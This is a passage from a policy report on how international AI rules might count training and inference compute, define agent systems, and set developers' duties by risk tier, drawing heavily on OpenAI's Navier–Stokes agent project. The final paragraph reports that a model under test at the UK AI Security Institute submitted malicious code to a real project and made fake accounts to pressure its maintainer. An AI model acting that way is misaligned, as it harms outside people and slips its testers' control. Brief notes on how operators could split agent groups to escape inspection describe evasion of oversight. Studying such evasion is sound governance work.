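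A full count for a distilled model would include training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce the outputs. Aguirre includes all of this. The European Commission exempts the teacher's training, but the compute used to generate private outputs still counts under its rule on synthetic data. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't mention distillation, but its principle that a model consists of parts trained together suggests that only the student's own training would count.

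For example, a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would use 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 1.2 trillion tokens. Training a student model with 70 billion parameters on ten passes through this text would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would be below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP if the rule counts its own training and the text generation, but above it if the rule also counts the teacher's training.

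| Counting rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Student's training | 5.0 × 10^24 | Below threshold |
| European Commission, if the outputs are public | Student's training | 5.0 × 10^24 | Below threshold |
| European Commission, if the outputs are private | Student's training and the teacher's outputs | 6.2 × 10^24 | Below threshold |
| European Commission, if the developer also rejects nine in ten private outputs | Student's training and ten times as many outputs | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above threshold |
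| Aguirre | Student's training, the teacher's outputs and the teacher's training | 5.6 × 10^25 | Above threshold |

Who made the student model may also matter. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as further development of the same model, and it mentions distillation as one reason for this broad definition. A student made by the same company as its teacher would therefore seem to share the teacher's status, even with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A student made by a different company would probably be a new model with its own count.

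Including the teacher's training makes sense if the aim is to estimate what the student can do, because much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. But under this rule, the total doesn't depend on how much the student learned. A toy model that a hobbyist trains on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would have a total of more than 5 × 10^25. The hobbyist may also be unable to work out the total, since many companies do not publish their training compute.

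A regime therefore needs to choose its counting rule and its limits together. DeepSeek-R1 is already above Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24. If that cap counted the compute used to train a teacher model, it would ban every new model trained on R1's outputs, however small. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27, the same rule would leave plenty of room for models trained on the outputs of today's models. A regime could also use a simple count for the threshold, which many developers would have to calculate, and a fuller count for the cap, which would concern only a few large companies.

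### Discarded experiments

Before the main training run, developers train many smaller models to try different settings, and discard most of them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these experiments out because information from a discarded version does not explicitly enter the final model. Aguirre leaves out trials that people reject on their own judgement. The European Commission exempts research that improves a model only through what humans learn from it. It also exempts safety tests and other evaluations, so more testing does not raise a developer's total.

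These rules produce the same total as long as people run the experiments. If researchers train 20 models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and choose the best, that model's total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP under every rule. But if a program compares the models and chooses one automatically, Aguirre's exemption no longer applies, and the Commission's probably doesn't either. Without an exemption, the total would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, while under the Forum's rule it would stay at 2 × 10^24. An exemption for human judgement will cover less as developers automate more of this work.

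The Commission's treatment of rejected models is also hard to reconcile with its treatment of rejected data. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and uses ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, on the grounds that the developer needed them all. A developer who trains 20 trial models to find the best one needs all 20 in much the same way.

### Merged and reused models

Developers can merge existing models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from an old one's weights. In both cases, the European Commission includes the compute used to train the original models in the new model's total. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, although the merging itself uses almost no compute.

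Adding the two models' totals is reasonable if the models are independent. But if both are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, the sum counts the base model's compute twice. The Commission's annex does not discuss this case. Aguirre's graph avoids the problem because each computation appears in it only once.

The Frontier Model Forum adds together the training compute of combined models if the developer trains them further as a unit. It is less clear how to count the compute if the developer averages the models' weights without training further. The Forum counts models separately if they only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter. Aguirre, however, also counts all the networks that contribute to an output, which matters for limits on running AI.

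### Number formats

Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, among other lengths, and they generally work faster with shorter numbers. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. The Forum does this because, in its view, capability depends mainly on how many operations are performed. Read literally, the 32-bit definition in Miotti's draft treaty might not cover a 16-bit training run. Aguirre prefers to count 16-bit operations, but his appendix gives no rate for converting other formats into them.

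A training run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations might take ten weeks with 16-bit numbers and five weeks with 8-bit numbers. Counting all operations equally gives the same total for both. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, the 8-bit run would total 8 × 10^24 and fall below a threshold of 10^25. Equal counting is the better guide to capability if the two models perform about equally well. But it makes hardware records harder to interpret, because the same chips can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit operations in the same time. An inspector would need to know the number format as well as the chip-hours.

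### When a modified model becomes a new one

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a standard has to specify when a company that does so becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

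For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on a trillion tokens would take much less, about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so a single fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

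A company that does not know the original total and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This substitute can be stricter. For example, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model with the same total as Llama would become the provider only if it could not find out the total.

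The AI Office's draft used fixed figures for everyone. It would also have given a company the systemic-risk duties if its modification brought the combined total above 10^25 FLOP, but the final guidelines dropped this condition. Without it, a model can exceed the threshold without any company being presumed to have those duties. For example, if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the combined total is 1.05 × 10^25. The second company would not normally become the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first is not responsible for work it did not do.

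A third may also be the wrong fraction. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done that training, the compute it used would have been well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still judge the change significant, since the fraction is only an indication, but a company that relied on the fraction would think it had no duties.

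*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the AI Act, describes a more direct approach, comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. Evaluators could compare their overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions. Such a test would have detected the change in R1-Zero. The drawback is that a company would learn whether it had become a provider only after finishing the work, whereas it can estimate compute in advance.

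### Margins of error and proof

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, they must keep monitoring the total in case later training takes the model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice at a similar point, when they commit the resources for pre-training. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that the model will exceed the threshold.

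In a notification, the developer gives the total training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it calculated the total. The Commission accepts an overall error of up to 30 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, and the AI Office's draft used the same limit.

With a 30 per cent margin, a developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25. That is tolerable for a threshold that leads to notification and testing. For a cap, the standard would have to specify whether the whole range or only the central estimate must stay below the limit. If the whole range had to stay below 10^27 FLOP, a developer could report at most about 7.7 × 10^26, which effectively lowers the cap by almost a quarter. If only the central estimate had to stay below it, some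 models over the cap would be legal. Even so, a 30 per cent error is much smaller than the elevenfold difference between the totals for the student model.

Better records would narrow the margin. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* had to estimate the number of tokens in DeepSeek's distillation data because the company reported only the number of samples, about 800,000. A measurement standard could require developers to record the number of tokens.

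Aguirre would raise the standard of evidence in stages. Developers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP would begin by providing well-documented, good-faith estimates every quarter. Later stages would require more precision, until each output of a model carried a cryptographically attested figure for the compute behind it. Secure hardware would record the computations and sign the record with a secret key, so anyone could check that the record came from that hardware and that nobody had altered it. Aguirre also describes training procedures that would prove which code and data a developer had used.

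Hardware that signs a record of the compute used would remove much of the uncertainty about utilisation and the length of a training run. Attesting everything in Aguirre's causal graph would be much harder. A student model's record would need to include the records of its teacher and of any models that taught the teacher. Some of these models were trained before such hardware existed, so developers would still have to rely on estimates for them. A signature also cannot show whether a person's edits to AI-written text were significant enough to end the causal chain.

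## Limits and standards for running AI systems

A developer could keep a training run well below a compute cap and then use far more compute to run the finished model. A law that limits only training would not prevent this. The extra compute could make the model much more capable by letting it reason for longer about each problem or run as thousands of copies that share their results.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a new model that can use tools and carry out long tasks) worked for 88 hours on a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a similar question about simpler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI's announcement does not compare the result with what a smaller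 group could do, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the number of agents and how much from the new model.

Ansari found in a September 2026 study, which rates the feasibility of 20 ways to govern inference, that existing EU, US and UK instruments attach no obligation to this kind of scaling. However much compute a provider uses to run its model, its duties stay the same if it is above the EU threshold, and it does not acquire those duties if it is below.

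One response is to measure inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training, and argues that a metric covering both would give a fuller view of a model's potential. However, much of that inference goes to answering separate questions from many users, which does not make the model more capable. A limit on running AI therefore needs a way to distinguish heavily used systems from highly capable ones.

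### The proposed speed limits

Two of the proposals that cap training compute also cap the speed of computation. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would have developers report their compute if it exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s, and sets a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The cap is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly, as well as from becoming too powerful. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the limits in *A Narrow Path* are ten times lower, at 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s.

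Scher and colleagues propose no cap on how fast AI systems run. They would require monitoring of any cluster faster than 16 H100s, whatever its chips are doing, but mainly to prevent illegal training. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* explains that the 16-H100 threshold works well with the agreement's training limits.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP/s) | Cap (FLOP/s) | H100s at the threshold | H100s at the cap |
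|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | None | 16 | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | 10^19 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 10^20 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These conversions assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, while 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s takes only about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth about $5 million, compared with 1,000 H100s, although part of this tenfold difference probably comes from counting operations on numbers with fewer bits.

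The lower limits would affect very different numbers of operators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about as much as 100 H100s. Only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Those counts include sites that do no AI work, but a regulator enforcing a threshold of 10^17 might still have to check thousands of buildings.

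Aguirre's exemption from strict liability, for systems at least ten times below his caps, adds an intermediate limit of 10^19 FLOP/s.

A limit in FLOP/s restricts a combination of model size, speed and number of copies. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an agent that uses a trillion active parameters and generates 50 tokens a second needs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Aguirre's threshold is equivalent to 10,000 such agents and his cap to a million. The same cap would allow 100,000 agents that each run ten times faster, or ten million that use a model a tenth of the size. The limit does not distinguish between these groups, though they might pose quite different dangers.

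### What counts as one system

If a chatbot with 500 billion active parameters sends 50 tokens a second to each of two million simultaneous users, it needs 10^20 FLOP/s, which is Aguirre's cap. Ten thousand cooperating agents that use the same model at the same speed need only 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, half of his lower threshold of 10^18. Yet the agents apply all their compute to one problem, while the chatbot's compute is split among two million users.

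Under Aguirre's formal definition, a system's computation rate is the compute used to produce its next output divided by the time between outputs. Only computation that could have affected the output counts, so each conversation with a chatbot is counted separately, rather than the whole service being counted as one system. Each conversation would then run at about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, far below the threshold.

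For a single network running at a steady rate, Aguirre also approximates the figure by the speed of the whole cluster. This works if the cluster is producing one series of connected outputs. But if an inspector applied it to a cluster that serves the public, the busiest chatbots would be illegal because they have many users.

The definition also needs a rule about time. Suppose 1,000 agents each use 10^14 FLOP/s for an hour and send their findings to another agent, which produces its next output one second later. All 3.6 × 10^20 operations could have affected that output. Dividing them by that one second gives 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is above Aguirre's cap, although the 1,000 agents together never exceeded 10^17 FLOP/s.

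Averaging over a longer period would remove this spike, but it could also hide a real one. A cluster that ran at ten times the cap for one hour and then stood idle for 87 hours would average about a tenth of the cap. A standard would have to specify the averaging period, perhaps a few minutes for the cap and a day or more for reporting.

A speed limit alone would also let a group of agents work indefinitely. Aguirre would prevent this by applying the cap of 10^27 FLOP to all the compute behind any output, including the compute used to run the model. If training took 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a group running at 10^20 FLOP/s would use up the remaining 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Agents that keep building on their earlier results would therefore eventually have to stop, or start again without those results. Compute used in separate chatbot conversations would not be added together.

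Drawing the boundary around hardware is simpler. The draft treaty quoted in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or are "networked to perform workloads together". An inspector can check the first two conditions without knowing what the chips are computing.

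Those two conditions would not reliably identify cooperating agents, because agents need very little bandwidth to communicate. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes, or about 8.5 a second. Even at 10 kilobytes each, the messages would average less than one megabit a second, which a home internet connection can carry. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says that inference does not need the large, centralised data centres used for big pre-training runs. A developer could therefore spread a group of agents across many small sites.

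The third condition would cover such a group, but it might also cover several data centres that serve the same chatbot. A workable definition probably has to count copies as one system only if they exchange results to complete a common task, wherever the chips are, which would exclude copies that answer unrelated users. This is harder to check than whether a cable connects the chips, and a developer could try to evade it by splitting a project among many customer accounts.

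### Applying the definition to OpenAI's agents

According to OpenAI's figures, the Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours, or roughly 410,000 a second. Multiplying that rate by two operations for each of the model's active parameters gives the compute per second needed to write the tokens. OpenAI's announcement does not give the model's size, so the table shows three possibilities.

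| Active parameters (assumed) | Compute to write the tokens (FLOP/s) | Speed of the cluster at 10 per cent utilisation (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^17 |
| 1 trillion | 8 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^18 |
| 10 trillion | 8 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^19 |

The last column allows for chips that spend much of their time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. With a trillion active parameters, the agents would be slightly below Aguirre's threshold if he counts the operations performed, as his definition suggests. They would be eight times above it if he counts the speed of the cluster, as his shortcut suggests.

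The table leaves out the compute used for reading. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet and one another's messages, and a model has to process every token it reads. An agent that reads 20 tokens for each one it writes could use many times more compute than the output figures imply, unless it can reuse earlier calculations.

The cost gives another estimate of the compute used. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026). The software developer Willison got the same amount by applying the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, to the 300 billion output tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted. The Navier–Stokes share of that would be $6.5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 training costs, $6.5 million would buy about 9 × 10^24 operations,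 or an average of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s over 88 hours.

This is more than 30 times the middle estimate for writing the tokens. It is very uncertain, because a sale price includes profit and because computing costs have changed since 2024. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the actual cost only in the "millions of dollars". If 3 × 10^19 is about right, the agents were above the cap in *A Narrow Path* but within Aguirre's regulated range.

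To settle the matter, a regulator would need the number of active parameters, the number of tokens the agents read and how many of the calculations for those tokens they reused. It could instead use the number and type of chips, their number format and their utilisation. Either way, it would need hourly figures, because OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes during the project and the average may be well below the peak.

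The regulator would then have to decide which agents belonged to the system. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, let them communicate only within their own group, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. It later used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received ideas collected this way, so the causal graph of its output includes other groups' work. The graph also includes the earlier solution to the simpler equations, which OpenAI gave to the agents.

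Aguirre's graph stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. If OpenAI's staff merely passed on the ideas Codex selected, all the contributing groups would count as one system, but if they substantially rewrote or redirected the work, each new prompt might start a new graph. The project's classification could depend on how much editing a few employees did.

OpenAI then had GPT-6 Astra spend 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check. Counting this as part of the same output would increase the total compute but lower the average speed if this final stage used fewer chips. Another reason to measure speed over short, fixed periods is that a developer could otherwise get under a speed limit by adding a slow final step.

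### What a standard for running would specify

A standard would have to define what counts as one system before operators could measure its compute. It could require a company to declare each large group of agents as a system, list the models and data centres involved, and identify which other groups can send it information. The company would update the declaration when it added agents or merged groups. The standard would also have to assign responsibility when a customer assembles a large group from rented agents. Aguirre's liability rules apply to those who create and host models, not to end users, and hosts are also better placed than customers to measure compute.

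The standard would specify whether to meter operations performed or the cluster's peak speed, what period to average over, and how to treat tokens that the model reads. Peak speed is easier to verify, but it overstates the compute that an inefficient system uses. A regulator could check peak speed first and let an operator above the limit provide detailed records. Aguirre would also have operators estimate the energy use and cost of each output.

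A cloud company can easily identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for a two-month training run. Ansari observes that inference instead involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. A group of agents spread across several providers might look like ordinary customers to each provider. The standard would therefore need rules for linking accounts and sharing information between providers.

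Logs would let an inspector reconstruct a run afterwards. They would have to include the model version, the chips it used, the number of tokens it read and wrote, the instructions people gave it and the messages between agents. Reading all 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes project at a minute each would take one person 45,000 hours, so inspectors would need software to find the important ones.

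Keeping such complete records of ordinary chatbot use would seriously intrude on users' privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. A standard could require only compute totals for separate conversations and reserve full message logs for large groups of agents, but this again depends on being able to distinguish the conversations from the groups.

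The operator must also be able to stop the system. Aguirre suggests licensing a model to perform only a limited amount of inference before it needs new permission, so that a regulator could turn it off by withholding the next licence. At 10^18 FLOP/s, a licence for 3.6 × 10^21 operations would last an hour. Shorter licences allow a faster stop but make the service more likely to be interrupted if the licensing system fails. The standard would need to set a maximum stopping time and require tests of stopping a whole group of agents, including those in other data centres. Ideally, the operator could stop the group without cutting off a public chatbot that runs on the same chips.

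Standards need to explicitly cover use inside the company, because a duty that begins with a model's public release would have missed the Navier–Stokes project. OpenAI started training the model on 28 August and put agents to work on 1 September, while training continued. During the project, it replaced the agents' model with a further trained version. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents, as it does in all its evaluations of frontier models. A standard would define what such safeguards must achieve, and would apply from the first large run even if the model never goes on sale.

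The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked out in detail what it requires during inference. Internal use also makes it harder to separate running from training, because a company can have a model reason at length and then train a new version to reach the same answers more quickly. GovAI warns that repeating this process could speed up progress while leaving policymakers less aware of what the best models can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also casts doubt on whether the distinction between training and inference will remain a reliable boundary for regulation. Compute spent on generating answers used for training should arguably count toward both the speed limit and the new model's training total.

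Much of the technology for these measures already exists. Ansari rated 15 of the 20 mechanisms in his study as having a technical basis in commercial use, though not necessarily in a form regulators could rely on. He assigned the ratings himself; a second person checked seven and agreed on five. The favourable ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari judged none of the mechanisms adequate against a capable state trying to evade them, which is a serious weakness for an international agreement.

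### Open-weight models

Most of these requirements depend on a company controlling the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without keeping logs, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Ansari's ratings cover only large commercial providers, and he treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

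The gap matters more when open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones. Rules that bind only companies running closed models would delay uncontrolled use of similar capabilities only until an open-weight model caught up. Ansari cites the researcher Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make governing AI by controlling compute partly obsolete, because people no longer depend on a few cloud providers to run them.

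Controlling hardware would still have some effect. A cloud company can meter an open-weight model and cut off a customer, even if the customer has removed the model's safeguards. Running a group above Aguirre's threshold takes about 1,000 H100s, which few people own. But distillation and other improvements let capable models run on less hardware, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes a growing shift from data centres to local or privately controlled machines.

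A fairly small private cluster could already run a large group of agents. An open-weight model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time would need about 330 H100s, at 10 per cent utilisation, to write tokens as fast as OpenAI's agents did. The agents would probably be much less capable than OpenAI's, but the group would be well below Aguirre's threshold. It would exceed the threshold of 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path*, unless the operator divided it among four containers and an inspector failed to notice that they were working together.

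Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria, and would have assessors assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without those safeguards. Regulators would then rely mostly on the decision to release a model rather than on rules for running it, because they can refuse permission for a release but cannot recall the copies afterwards.

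## What developers would have to do in each tier

Most proposals for an international regime name the duties of developers below the cap without explaining them. Aguirre gives the fullest list in an appendix to his essay. He sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, with separate requirements for training a system and deploying it (releasing it for use).

| Tier | Trigger | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
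|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level; independent audits; national approval |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority's prior approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing the same limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to misuse |
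| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP/s of inference | Prohibited | Prohibited |

An RT-2 system would need approval in every country where people can use it, so a chatbot available in 100 countries could need 100 approvals. An international standard would at least let the developer send the same safety case to every national authority.

Only RT-4 depends on compute, and its trigger is ambiguous. It covers any model that "also exceeds" one of the caps, which could mean every model above a cap or only those that already meet the conditions for RT-3. A weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would be illegal on the first reading but might need only an RT-1 safety case on the second. Elsewhere, Aguirre describes the caps as hard limits on AI computation, which favours the first reading.

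### Defining autonomy, generality and intelligence

The lower tiers depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, as Aguirre defines them. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it was not deliberately trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

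Aguirre counts GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in this sense, which puts it in RT-1. He counts MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being told the rules, as both general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. Oddly, MuZero would therefore need registration, a safety case and independent audits, while GPT-4 might need none of these. But in another appendix of the same essay, Aguirre would require registration of every training run above 10^25 FLOP, which includes GPT-4's.

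A standards body would have to replace these definitions with tests. For autonomy, it might choose tasks that take a skilled person a day, give the system a standard set of tools, and call it strong if it completes half the tasks without help. For intelligence, it could specify the exams or work samples, the experts to compare the system with, and the score it must match. Generality is harder to test because the definition concerns tasks the system was not trained for, and developers can train on any tasks the standard publishes.

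The tests would also come too late for some of the duties. A developer has to register an RT-2 system and get approval for an RT-3 system when training it, but can measure the three qualities only afterwards. If a model turned out more autonomous than planned, its developer would have trained an RT-3 system without permission.

Because developers can estimate compute in advance, the standard could presume that any model above a certain amount of compute belongs in RT-3 until tests place it lower. Developers of smaller models would then avoid most of the testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds for a similar reason, arguing that they are the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. It responded to California's governor, who had questioned whether rules should depend on compute rather than a system's actual risks. A presumption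 based on compute would miss small but dangerous models, such as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, unless the standard also listed some dangerous uses.

The tiers may no longer distinguish between leading developers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, which seem to have run on a general-purpose model, would probably count as strong in all three qualities. If every large company's best models also do, RT-3 is effectively the standard for the frontier, and its many requirements matter far more than those of the lower tiers.

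### What the other proposals require

Miotti's treaty gives only examples of suitable safeguards. These include predicting dangerous capabilities and probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of each chain of events that could lead to an accident.

Scher and colleagues describe training in much more detail. Before a run between their threshold and cap could begin, the agreement's technical body would receive an estimate of the compute and have supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the data centre, would check the code against the list of permitted methods and would both have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

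Keeping two inspectors on site would probably cost more than the smallest runs. The draft allows the technical body to make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. Many small developers would presumably apply for an exception.

The conditional treaty relies on audits instead of a list of methods. Scholefield and colleagues would have AI safety institutes or other public bodies test models at agreed intervals during development, with some access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and governance. A governance audit would cover risk management and safety culture, which is whether people in the organisation give safety the priority it needs. Nuclear inspectors assess safety culture by visiting sites, reading procedures and interviewing staff.

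Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined duties for frontier developers under US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An inspector could easily check the dates, but a standard would first have to define "much stronger" and decide whether routine programming counts as helping.

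### Two lists already in use

The nearest things to a working standard come from the EU and California. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

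A California law, SB 53, requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. The framework must cover ten subjects, including outside assessment and security. The law does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

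According to the Code's preamble, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate such standards. A good international standard could therefore affect companies in both places before any treaty existed.

Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, complained in June 2026 that the AI safety community had failed to produce usable standards. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, describes the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards as a common theme. Achiam's complaint is fairer for some of the developers' duties than for others.

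### Registration

Registration is the easiest duty to specify. A clause could require the developer to file a form before training starts, giving the company's name, data centres, estimated compute and how the developer calculated it, intended use and expected tier. It would also set the size of change that requires an update, such as a 30 per cent increase in compute. Inspectors could compare the form with chip records and bills, which is close to an accepted test once everyone counts compute the same way.

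The EU already has most of these requirements. A signatory of the Code must confirm its safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days.

SB 53 does not require registration before training. The main public document it requires for each model is a transparency report, due by the day of release, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

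Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models used internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort took only days, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive long after a project like that had ended.

### Information security

Information security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as those of an open-weight model. Under the Code, companies must protect their models and physical infrastructure until they publish or securely delete the weights. They must also set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers, including outsiders and disloyal employees, the protection should stop, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased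 weights from people inside and outside the company.

A testable clause would specify the same attackers for every developer. It might require that a team of professional hackers, with six months and a fixed budget, fail to copy the weights. It could also limit how quickly data can leave the servers. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the whole model over the network would take 100 days, which would give the company time to notice.

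Security audits are well established in other high-risk industries, so a standard for AI could borrow much from them. Scholefield and colleagues consider these audits ready for use now. But if an audit team tries to break in and fails, that doesn't guarantee that a determined government would fail too, and governments are the attackers that matter most if the model has military uses.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This exemption is sensible in itself, since a thief would gain little, but an international standard should not copy it without considering its effect under a compute cap. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, new models would probably start out weaker than the best open-weight models already available, so the exemption would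 cover most of the regulated range. Under Aguirre's cap, the exemption's reach would depend on the best open-weight model available at the time.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's development and a full risk assessment before release. Developers choose what triggers the lighter tests, such as dates, stages of development or amounts of training or inference compute. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to describe how they define and assess dangerous levels of capability.

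A clause that two laboratories could apply in the same way would have to specify the tasks, the tools and compute available to the model, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. It would also have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out the model's best performance, for example by fine-tuning it for the task. Extra inference compute can make a model more capable, so a test with a small compute budget is weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

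Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering exam questions about biology is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. A standard could use simple tests to clear weak models quickly and save expensive, realistic tests for the rest.

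The reassuring part of this argument assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it would elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

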